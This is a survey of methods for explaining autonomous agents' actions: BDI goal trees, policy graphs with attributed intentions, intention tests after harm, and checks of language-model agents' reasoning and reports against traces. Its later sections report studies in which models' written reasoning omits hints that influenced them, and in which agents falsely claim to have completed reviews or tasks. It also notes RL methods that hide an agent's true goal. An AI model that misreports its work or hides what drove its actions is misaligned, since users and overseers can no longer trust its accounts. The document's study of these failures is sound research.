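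The three goals overlap, since anyone who wants kitchen coffee wants coffee. The usual version of the function therefore drops "I wanted to get coffee" and "I wanted to get a staff card", which leaves six factors.

The preference for kitchen coffee is surprising because Winikoff and colleagues describe Jo as caring about quality first, then money, then distance, and the kitchen coffee has the lowest quality of the three. It makes sense if cost and distance can sometimes override quality, and the notes on each option let the explainer say so. The tree has no such notes for the two cards, so the explainer can report that Jo preferred one card to the other, but not why.

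The table shows Jo's beliefs at the time, which could be false. If Ann was working quietly behind a closed door and Jo thought she was out, "Ann was not in her office" would still be a faithful explanation of what Jo did. "I thought Ann was out" would be better, because it doesn't commit the speaker to a false statement about Ann.

### Preparation and failed attempts

Some actions make sense only as preparation for others. Jo goes to the kitchen, for example, because the coffee machine can only be used there. Winikoff and colleagues include factors of the form "I did A in order to be able to do B" to explain such actions. The function links A to B if B requires the post-condition of A and the agent can never do B without first doing A. Going to the kitchen meets both criteria, since the tree contains no other way to get there. The kitchen robot prepares in the same way when it opens the dishwasher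 before fetching the cups.

Getting one's own card fails the second test because Jo could use the machine with a colleague's card. The link belongs one level up, between getting any staff card and using the machine. The function can find this link because it works out a goal's pre- and post-conditions by combining those of its children.

When an action fails, the agent looks at the node above it. If that is an AND or SEQ node, it fails too, because the agent needed to complete all of its children. The agent then moves up another level. When it reaches an OR node, it tries another option. The OR node fails only if no options are left.

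Suppose Jo decides on office coffee, but Ann leaves for a meeting before Jo arrives. Jo can't get a pod, so the plan fails and Jo goes to the shop. The usual rules would explain the office option misleadingly, because Jo chose it and had to abandon it. Winikoff and colleagues exclude failed nodes from those rules and give each failed option its own factor, "I tried N but it failed". The explanation for going to the shop is then that Jo had money, prefers good coffee to bad, and had already tried and failed to get pod coffee.

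This is more honest than an answer that leaves out the first attempt. It still doesn't mention Ann's meeting, which the listener would probably ask about next.

### Turning factors into English

The function returns symbols, and a second algorithm turns them into sentences using fixed patterns. If someone asks why the agent paid at the shop, the answer starts with "I had Money", then gives the preference for shop coffee and the link from paying to getting the coffee, and ends with "I desired to getShopCoffee".

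The wording of a preference depends on how the agent ranks the attributes. If quality matters most, the answer is that shop coffee has the best quality and quality is the most important attribute. If the agent goes against its most important attribute, the algorithm uses a "despite" pattern, as in "The agent chose kitchen coffee despite its poorer quality, because it was cheaper and closer than shop coffee." This pattern would suit the staff-card answer.

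When two attributes are equally important, the answer can be one-sided. Winikoff and colleagues give a case in which quality and price matter equally to the agent, distance matters less, and the agent starts out near the shop. The answer is that shop coffee is better than the other two options on quality and distance. It leaves out price, even though the shop is the most expensive option.

Labels such as "getShopCoffee" are another problem. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, deal with it by having a programmer write a dictionary of English phrases for each application. Their explainer works backwards through a trace, explaining an action by the plan that contained it, and the plan by the belief that allowed the agent to select it. It then stops unless the user clicks on part of the answer to ask for more. Because an agent may switch between tasks, the explainer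 also numbers the agent's intentions so that it doesn't explain an action by a plan from a different task.

Koeman and colleagues tried this on a prototype agent that guides an unmanned aircraft around oil rigs and wind farms. The dictionary turned "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2", which is still of little use to anyone who doesn't know which route is route 2. The agent's developers thought the explanations would help its users, who would be experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs, but the researchers had not yet asked the users.

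### The earlier fixed patterns

Maaike Harbers and colleagues had already explained BDI agents by combining a tree of goals with a log of behaviour. They used fixed patterns that each pick one kind of item from a particular place in the tree. One gives the goal above the action, another the belief that enabled it, and another the goal or action that comes next. For Jo's card, these would produce "I wanted to get a staff card", "I had my own card" and "I was going to the kitchen next". The patterns can also be combined, and Winikoff and colleagues illustrate Harbers's method with a goal and an enabling belief: "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room."

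Fixed patterns are easy to program and give short answers. But none of these patterns includes the options the agent passed over, so none can explain why Jo used one card when another was available. They also fix in advance what the listener will hear. The 2021 function gathers every factor its rules allow and leaves the selection for afterwards. This makes it more adaptable, but the answer is longer if nobody narrows down the factors.

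*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* also criticises Harbers and colleagues for not connecting their patterns to the evidence on how people explain their own behaviour. This leaves the choice of patterns without much justification, though the patterns may still give good explanations.

### What the tree has to get right

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The running time of Winikoff and colleagues' algorithm grows linearly with the number of nodes in the tree, and the trees can be quite small. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* uses a tree for a pancake-making robot as a guide to realistic sizes. That tree has 22 nodes, 14 of them actions.

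Writing the tree takes more effort. A BDI program supplies the plans and their conditions, but often not the rest of what the tree needs. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues point out in *AgentSpeaX* that the core of AgentSpeak, a common language for BDI agents, has no pre- or post-conditions for actions. Someone has to add them, along with any notes about cost or quality. If any of this information is missing, the explainer leaves out the factors that depend on it. The researchers prefer this to guessing because it makes the answer less detailed but not false.

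The labels in the goal tree must also make sense to outsiders. In one test scenario in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies to a first responder. Its full explanation for handing over the supplies includes "I have a task to guide the first responder". Software generated the explanation from a goal tree, and a person then put it into English. A reader can't tell whether the drone misunderstood its job or a human gave one of its goals the wrong name.

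A goal tree also doesn't record when things happen, which causes trouble when an agent runs the same plan more than once. *AgentSpeaX* gives the example of a cleaning robot that checks one place after another for rubbish. If someone asks why it picked up a piece of rubbish, the explanatory factors include both a belief that there was rubbish and a belief that there wasn't. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues resolve the contradiction by attaching a time to every factor, which shows that the robot believed at step 1 that there was no rubbish and at step 2 that there was. They converted the robot's run into the explainer's format by hand, although they have also built software that records such runs automatically.

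The trace can provide evidence for a factor as well as the time it arose. In *Ex-Plan*, a household robot goes to fetch its owner a beer, finds none in the fridge and orders more. The goal-tree method explains this by the robot's goal that the owner should have a beer and its beliefs that it was at the fridge, had no beer in hand and saw none available. *Ex-Plan* instead returns the trace entry where the robot stopped believing that the fridge contained beer. An engineer could check that entry against the sensor readings from that time to see whether the robot was right.

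Even with good labels and times, the explanation is faithful only if the tree drives the behaviour. A BDI agent that runs the plans in the tree meets this requirement fairly well for goals and beliefs. Preferences are more doubtful, because the rule for OR nodes infers a preference whenever the agent had another option and didn't take it. In Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak, the agent takes the first plan in the file whose condition holds. If Jo worked like that, "I preferred my own card to a colleague's" would describe a comparison Jo never made.

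*AgentSpeaX* therefore includes a Jason agent's preference in an explanation only if the program supplies preference information separately. *Ex-Plan* has the same limitation. If the log doesn't record why the agent selected a plan, *Ex-Plan* can show that an alternative was blocked, but it can't always explain why the agent chose one available plan over another.

An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error may have no written plans. Someone could still draw a sensible-looking goal tree for it, and the explanation function would produce fluent reasons from that tree, but they would be the reasons that person thought the agent should have.

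## Inferring goals from behaviour when none are written down

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The programmer supplies a reward, a number that the agent receives after each step. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action in each situation, so that it collects more reward. A policy contains no goal tree where an explainer could look up the reason for an action. The reward is a poor substitute because outsiders often can't see it, and even when they can, the agent may have learned to do something other than what the reward encouraged.

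Even when an agent's goals aren't written down, an explainer can watch the agent and work out which goals would account for its behaviour, as people already do. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, give the example of a cleaning robot that stops cleaning and drives away. An observer may guess that it has gone to recharge a low battery, but could easily be wrong. The researchers want to turn such guesses into hypotheses that people can check against a record of what the agent did.

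### Policy graphs

A policy graph shows what an agent does in each kind of situation and what tends to happen next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues drew such graphs for agents that play Overcooked, a simple video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A cook puts three onions into a pot, waits for the soup, scoops it into a dish and takes it to a serving area, which is the only step that earns a reward.

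The researchers describe each moment of the game with a few predicates, which are readable statements that are either true or false, such as "the agent is holding a dish" or "the soup in the pot is ready". Moments with the same predicates count as the same state. The researchers then watch the agent play 1,500 games of up to 400 steps and count how often it takes each action in each state. If the agent was in a certain state 100 times and picked up soup in 60 of them, the estimated probability of that action in that state is 0.6. They estimate the probability of each action's results in the same way. The method doesn't require access to the agent's program.

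Next, a person proposes a goal, which the researchers call a "desire". It consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them. For serving soup, the states are those in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving area, and the action is "interact", the game's all-purpose command. The probability that the agent will fulfil the goal from state s is

I(s) = Σ P(path) · P(action | end of path),

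summed over every path from s to one of the goal's states. P(path) multiplies together the probabilities of all the actions and results along the way. Suppose an agent holding soup walks to the serving area with probability 0.8, serves the soup there with probability 0.9, and otherwise wanders off for good. Its probability of serving is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The person who wants the explanation also sets a commitment threshold. If I(s) reaches the threshold, the method attributes to the agent an intention to fulfil the goal. In this example, it attributes an intention to serve soup at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

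### Answering what, why and how

Explanations from earlier policy graphs answered "why" questions only with conditions, such as "the robot moved north because it was south of the delivery area and holding a part." Adding goals lets the explainer give a purpose, which people usually prefer as an explanation of an intentional act.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that had learned to cook alongside an imitation of a human player. It is standing in front of a pot of finished soup with a dish in its hands. Someone could ask three questions:

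- **What do you intend to do?** The method lists every goal that reaches the threshold. Here the only one is serving soup, with a probability of 0.505.
- **Why do you interact with the pot?** The method looks for an attributed goal that the action makes more likely. Interacting raises the probability of serving by 0.08 on average, so the answer is that it furthers serving.
- **How do you plan to serve the soup?** The method follows the most promising step from each state. The agent will pick up the soup, go right, go down and serve, and the probability of serving rises to 0.82, 0.89 and 1.0 along the way.

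The route in the last answer assumes the best possible outcome at each step, so its first figure is much higher than you would expect from an average gain of 0.08. A second version of the algorithm samples random continuations, including those where the agent gives up.

With a threshold of 0.51, the agent would have had no intention, and the first two questions would have had no answer. The researchers examined the graph further to find out why the probability was so low. The other cook was near the dishes and might have been picking one up. A cook stuck with an unused dish stops making soup, so the agent often abandons its own delivery and lets its partner serve. This reason is probably what an observer would most want to know, but none of the three answers includes it.

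The method can also explain gambles. If an action might raise the probability of reaching the goal but doesn't raise it on average, like buying a lottery ticket, the explainer can report the chance and size of the gain. To answer "why not go left?", it would compare the reasons for going left with the reasons for the action the agent chose, which works only if the agent has tried both. In the example, the agent had only ever interacted, gone up or gone down, so the graph contains no information about going left.

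### How much of the behaviour the goals explain

Two measures show how well a set of goals fits an agent. One is the share of time during which the method attributes at least one intention to the agent. The other is the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention attributed to it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, tests three kinds of goal: starting a pot, adding onions to it and serving soup. These are some of its results with a threshold of 0.5.

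| Agent | Time with an attributed intention | Probability of fulfilling it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained agent that can reach the pots and serving area | 77% | 91% |
| Trained agents that mainly serve soup in a cramped kitchen | 15% | Very high |
| Trained agents that can't reach the pots or serving area | 0% | Nothing to measure |
| Agent that acts at random in the cramped kitchen | Under 0.1% | High |

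A lower threshold for attributing intentions explains more of the agent's behaviour but also yields more intentions that the agent won't fulfil. The person asking for an explanation can choose the threshold. An investigator would presumably set it higher than a player who wants to know what a teammate is trying to do.

A low share of explained time can have several causes. The agents that served soup spent most of their time apparently idle. The agents that couldn't reach a pot had the useful job of passing onions and dishes over the counter, but nobody had put that on the list of goals. In another game, an agent showed no intention between steps 200 and 280, while both pots were full of soup and its partner kept putting onions on the counter instead of passing it a dish.

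The second measure makes agents look somewhat better than they are. It averages only probabilities that reach the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it can't be lower than 50%. Even the random agent scored well, because it sometimes got into a position from which random moves would eventually fulfil a goal. The two measures therefore have to be read together.

Both measures of intention also depend on the choice of predicates. To check this choice, the researchers built copies of the agents that selected actions using only the probabilities in the graph. In one kitchen, an agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. When the predicates left out the partner, the copy scored zero. Adding the partner's position brought the copy's score up to the original's. But the two measures hardly changed between these sets of predicates, so good values on them don't guarantee that the graph captures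 the agent's policy.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the first measure "interpretability", but it shows only how often the method produces an answer. They did not test whether people understood the answers.

### Testing whether an agent acted towards an outcome

The random agent's scores show a weakness in inferring an intention from a high probability of reaching a goal. An agent may be likely to reach a goal because it is trying to, or because most ways of acting would lead there. Montese (2026) criticises policy graphs on these grounds in *Explaining Agent Intentions*. She is developing a remedy that also calculates the highest probability the agent could achieve if it chose every action to reach that goal.

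Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, had already used such a maximum, together with a minimum, in a test meant for inquiries after an agent has caused harm. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Software then calculates three probabilities of the harmful outcome: P_agent under the agent's own policy, and P_max and P_min under the policies most and least likely to bring it about. From these come two numbers:

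σ = P_max − P_min

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The "scope of agency" is how much influence the agent had over the outcome. The "intention quotient" is where the agent's policy falls on a scale from 0, the policy that best avoids the outcome, to 1, the policy that best achieves it.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a vase. The table gives invented figures for two versions of the accident, one in a wide, dry corridor and one on a wet floor where the robot is already sliding.

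| | P_min | P_max | P_agent | Influence σ | Quotient ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wet floor | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The robot's perfect quotient on the wet floor is very weak evidence that it was trying to hit the vase, since even the most careful policy would have hit it 94% of the time. The dry corridor provides much better evidence, because the robot could easily have avoided the vase there and its policy still made a collision likely. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotient over a whole run, they weight each moment by the agent's influence, so a moment like the one in the dry corridor would count 40 times as much as one like that on the wet floor.

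In the paper's own example, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The test for intention required an average influence of at least 0.5 to draw any conclusion. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The crash had a quotient of 0.73 but an influence of only 0.18, so the test was inconclusive.

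The researchers then generated variations on the crash, changing how slippery the road was, how cautiously the pedestrian behaved and whether the truck was there. With 20 variations added to the original, the average influence reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84, which counted as evidence that the car acted towards hitting the pedestrian. In this case, the quotient was already 0.78 after five variations, so the later ones mainly raised the influence. This eases the concern that the procedure might favour a positive result because it adds variations until it can reach a verdict or hits a limit.

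The verdict was correct, since Cano Córdoba had programmed this car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). A cautious driver scored 0.14. A reckless driver, which ignored the pedestrian, scored about 0.53, and the test was still inconclusive after 100 traces. These results show that the test can separate three very different drivers in one small simulation. The researchers had built that world, so they knew the correct model of it, whereas a real investigator would have to build a model of the road, the car and the pedestrian. If the agent is a neural network, the investigator would also have to translate its behaviour into a policy within that model.

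### Agents with several goals

Real agents usually have more than one goal, but many methods assume that they pursue one at a time or look only for the most probable one. Montese describes a self-driving car that brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in as it is moving into the lane on its left. A good explanation would be that the car intended both to change lanes and to stay safe, and put safety first when the two conflicted. Listing a probability for each goal would leave out how the car prioritised them.

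*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) reports a similar difficulty. A car braked while it had an attributed intention to change lanes, although braking hardly made the lane change more likely. The researchers suggest that the car was probably pursuing other goals they had not yet included. This is plausible, but anyone could say the same about any action the listed goals fail to explain. To support this explanation, the researchers would have to add the missing goal and show that it also predicts what the car does in other situations.

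Sometimes an agent has no priority among its goals. One of the Overcooked agents spent about 30 steps with an attributed intention to cook in each of two pots, then used one of them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded from the rest of its behaviour that it was choosing between pots at random, so an explanation that it preferred the second pot would have been unfounded.

Having several goals also affects the intention quotient, because an agent that balances them will rarely do the best it can for any one. A car whose goals are to reach its destination and avoid hitting anyone could reduce the risk further by staying parked. To keep the comparison fair, Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres. Including cars that barely move would lower P_min and give any driver below the maximum a higher quotient for hitting the pedestrian.

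A quotient near the middle, such as 0.5, is especially hard to interpret because it could have several causes. Cano Córdoba associates middling values with recklessness or negligence, as in the driver that ignored the pedestrian. He also says an agent may score below the maximum for a goal it is pursuing because it has competing goals, unfinished training or an inaccurate model of the world.

### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

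A goal can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly without being the agent's goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which search for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, have this problem. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Doubling every reward also doesn't change which policy is best. The researcher has to add assumptions to choose among the rewards that fit, and the behaviour can't confirm those assumptions.

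With policy graphs, a person proposes some goals so that the method doesn't have to search through every possible one. This makes the answers easier to understand, but the person may not have thought of the right goal. In the cramped Overcooked kitchen, one trained agent only filled pots and its partner only served. The method attributes an intention to cook to the first agent, but training had rewarded both agents only for deliveries. The first agent's goal might be to fill pots or to get soup served, and in an ordinary game it would handle the onions the same way in either case.

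One way to find out would be to block the serving area and see whether the agent keeps filling pots. The result could still be misleading, because a learned policy may behave senselessly in a situation it has never encountered. Another Overcooked agent, holding soup next to the serving area, found an onion on the counter in front of it, a combination that appeared in none of the recorded games. It alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning around, and never served the soup, but this doesn't show that serving was no longer its goal.

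False beliefs create the same problem. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera mistakes the number 30 on speed signs for 80. In a 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, and his test would find evidence that it intends to speed in slow areas, although it is trying to drive at the limit. He replies that for other road users the fault is systematic and has the same effect as intentional speeding. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but an engineer who believed the explanation would look for the fault in the car's goals instead of its camera. Replacing the sign with one for 20 km/h would show whether the car misreads signs or intends to speed. A car that misreads only the number 30 would slow down, while a car that speeds wherever the limit is low would not.

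Cano Córdoba claims only to find "evidence of intentional behaviour", because the test doesn't examine beliefs and a random agent could by chance act just like one with the goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues defend attributed intentions as useful and testable, but accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions. Both positions support saying that a goal accounts for what the agent did in the situations studied. The explanation "It did this because it wanted to serve soup" claims more than that, but a listener is unlikely to notice the difference.

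These inferences also assume that the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. Cano Córdoba notes that researchers have developed reinforcement-learning methods that hide an agent's true goal, and that agents trained with them could fool inverse reinforcement learning. Such an agent would choose actions that also fit a more innocent goal, so more such observations could make the wrong explanation look better supported.

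## Explaining language-model agents from the record of what they did

Language-model agents write English as they work, including what look like reasons for their actions. An explainer can quote these reasons instead of inferring goals from behaviour, but needs to check them against a record such as the trace, because the agent's text may not match what led to an action, or even what the agent did.

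Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel in Lisbon for Friday night for under €150, with free cancellation. The trace starts with that request, followed by the agent's reasoning text, its tool calls (such as a hotel search with dates and a price limit), the results, any error messages and the final answer. The logging software adds details such as timestamps and call identifiers.

The whole trace would explain very little to most people. Vineis and colleagues found that a trace and the instructions for summarising it could exceed 250,000 tokens, or word fragments, which is about as much text as a long novel. The trace also doesn't record omissions, so if the agent never looked up the cancellation terms, the reader would have to notice that the step was missing.

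An explainer can get a shorter account from the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, its report afterwards, or another program that reconstructs events from the trace.

### Reasoning written before acting

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for this text to count as a faithful explanation:

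- Each step affects the conclusion, so replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some unstated factor.
- The text includes every critical cause, though it needn't describe every computation.
- The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logical correctness.

The last condition is debatable, because a model can reason badly yet describe that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and don't apply it strictly.

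Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause by planting one. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

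*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Three methods of classifying whether a model had acknowledged the hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

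The result also depends on which text people see. Using a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. The search may count passing mentions, but a user who sees only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

Researchers disagree about how much these tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might prompt a model to look at option C again, and the model might then find a good argument for it. The written argument would be incomplete, but it could still have helped produce the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but think any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.

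A model's written steps can misrepresent how it reached its answer, whether or not it mentions a hint. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would have reached a different answer. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They examined the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backwards from 4 and made up an intermediate value to fit.

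These experiments used single questions, while *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested agents that made repeated decisions at a simulated poker table. In one version, the agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the chance of winning at which paying to stay in would break even), a rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if its chance was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

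The agents nearly always did what they had just written they would do. The stated decision differed from the action in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. Software that searched ordinary prose for the decision had reported a mismatch in 22% to 26% of cases, largely because it counted passing mentions of other options as the decision.

The stated reasons were less reliable. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under its own rule it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Wang found 218 such errors in 1,928 decisions by this model, and all but one were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

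An explanation that quoted only the numbers and the rule would therefore have been misleading. The vague remark about a marginal hand was probably more accurate, because the model erred towards caution so consistently. But Wang's main checks compare one part of the agent's output with another, so they can't establish what caused either part. An agent could write "call" and then call even if something it never mentioned had caused both.

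### An illusion of explanation

Even inaccurate reasoning text can make people feel that they understand an agent. Vineis and colleagues cite Ehsan, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, for the warning that disclosing a chain of thought may create an illusion of explainability. The proposed alternative is to design explanations around what people need to understand, which for an agent includes the further actions that one action could trigger and the risks involved. A fluent paragraph about a hotel's price and location may leave the user feeling that they have followed the decision, even if it covers none of this.

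A paper from the same workshop, *Chain-of-Thought* (2026), goes further, calling such text a palatable fiction. It disputes the assumption that a machine's internal concepts map onto human ones in a way language can convey. On this view, readers accept the text because it is coherent, even though nothing ties it to what caused the action.

Reasoning text sometimes contributes to a model's answer. Young cites experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. But readers can't easily tell when the text contributes. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites a study in which people failed to identify the causal relations in how a model had generated its reasoning text.

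Errors in the text are a particular problem when agents pass work to one another. Watkins, Moss and Manuvinakurike, in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of Explanations in Agentic AI Systems*, warn of "explanations without explainability", meaning text that appears to explain how the agents work but is wrong or misleading. Researchers often rely on such text anyway. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought based their main claims on treating them as an account of how the model works. Among papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 14 of 37. Barez and colleagues would still use the text for communication and for monitoring models, provided people don't treat it as sufficient evidence of how a decision was made.

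### What agents report afterwards

An agent can also describe its work afterwards, in a final report or in reply to a question. Barez and colleagues give an example in which such a description was incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for adding numbers of about that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add the digits and carry the one. The answer was right, but the description left out the stored pattern.

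Most people can't check a claim about a model's internal arithmetic, but they can easily check an agent's claim that it read a file by comparing it with the trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) checked such file-reading claims for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave each agent a set of files to review, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough to fit in the model's working memory. An agent got credit for reading a file if any tool call returned at least one line unique to that file.

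Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Another language model then compared the agents' reports with the list of files they had read.

| Report on an incomplete review | Share of the 774 runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed that the review was complete | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Disclosed the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two rows misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading.

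The false reports also concealed mistakes. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them. Agents that had read something from every file missed 32.4%. Agents that disclosed a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates come from demanding tasks, so they shouldn't be taken as typical. Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

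False reports are common in ordinary work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. Others misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

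In one case, a user complained that a database was missing some tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that this would ensure the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent examined its own routine only after the user complained again, and found that the routine discarded every command it was supposed to run.

A follow-up question can therefore produce a better explanation if it makes the agent go back and check. But Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent conceded, so their sample doesn't show how often an agent would defend a false claim. A concession also doesn't prove that there was an error. For 56 of the 395 conceded claims, the records weren't enough to determine what had happened.

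Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests coding agents on building other agents. Nine of the agents' reports conflicted with the records, and all nine were claims of completion. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records.

A false report doesn't show that an agent intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as a mismatch between the report and the trace, and makes no claim about intent. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since writing "I reviewed every file" takes much less effort than reviewing them. They didn't test this, but OpenAI has given a similar explanation for false claims by its o3 model.

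### Reconstructing the account from the trace

Vineis and colleagues use a separate program to explain what the agent did. The program first converts the record of the agent's run to a standard format with six types of entry: the user's request, tool inputs, tool outputs, the agent's reflections, errors and the final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what the outside world returned.

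A language model then splits the request into requirements that someone could check separately. In the hotel example, the room must be in Lisbon, be available on Friday, cost less than €150 and come with free cancellation.

For each requirement at each step, the model then judges from the agent's next action whether the agent treated the requirement as settled. Booking a room, for example, implies that the agent had stopped looking for the cancellation terms. The model also checks the agent's own text and the tool results for evidence that the requirement was met. It must cite a trace entry for anything it marks as settled or supported.

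Ordinary code checks these citations and discards any that point to a missing entry or one of the wrong type. An optional further check tests whether the cited entry implies that the requirement was met. The code then assigns one of eight labels based on the three yes-or-no findings. The last column applies them to the cancellation terms.

| Treated as settled? | Evidence in agent's text? | Evidence in tool results? | Label | What the agent might have done |
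|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Saw that cancellation was free, noted it and booked |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | Wrote that cancellation was free without looking, and booked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Got a result showing free cancellation and booked without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Had no information about the terms and went to look for them |
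| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Booked with no information about the terms |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Wrote that cancellation was free, then went to look for the terms |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Got a result showing free cancellation, then searched for the terms again |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Saw and noted the terms, then searched for them again |

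Vineis and colleagues count the first four as agreement between behaviour and evidence and the last four as mismatches. The program puts the labels, the citations and the changes from step to step into the structured report. A language model writes the final narrative and may use only what is in this report.

Suppose the search results listed a room at the Aurora in Lisbon for €120 on Friday but didn't give the cancellation terms, and the agent booked it. In its final answer, the agent might say that the Aurora meets all the user's requirements. The program would label the first three requirements "externally grounded" and free cancellation "ungrounded". A narrative based on the report could read: "The agent found a room at the Aurora within your budget and booked it. There is no record that it checked whether you can cancel for free."

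The labels don't show whether the agent behaved sensibly. An agent that writes "cancellation is free" without checking, then books, counts as self-grounded, which is a form of agreement. An agent that writes the same sentence and then looks up the terms gets a mismatch label, although it was more careful. A person checking the report should therefore look at the source of the evidence as well as the label.

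### How well the reconstruction works

Vineis and colleagues tried the method on 548 traces from three agents answering research questions. Two of the agents had tools such as web search, a calculator and a PDF reader. The researchers compared the resulting narratives with ones they got by simply giving the same language model the trace and asking it to explain what the agent had done.

The human evaluation used 32 traces drawn from only 12 questions. Evaluators rated 89 narratives, including 32 from the full method and 26 from the simpler approach.

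| Result | Full method | Model explains the trace directly |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative after 20 attempts (548 traces) | 0% | 18.1% |
| At least partly faithful to the trace (human ratings) | 100% | 54% |
| Covers the essential information (human ratings) | 94% | 73% |
| Good explanation overall (human ratings) | 97% | 31% |

The figures in the third column suggest that people might accept a poor explanation because it seems complete. Evaluators thought most of the direct narratives covered the essential information, but judged nearly half of them unfaithful to the trace. Some attempts produced no narrative because of limits on the researchers' free Gemini plan, so another service might have failed less often.

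The researchers also tested the structured reports themselves. A person read each of the 32 traces and wrote a reference report without using the software's versions. The score was the share of requirements across all steps that a generated report got right. The full method scored 0.82 on average, and a language model asked to fill in the same report in one go scored 0.06. A single wrong citation made the whole item count as an error, so a score of 0.06 doesn't mean that 94% of what the model wrote was false.

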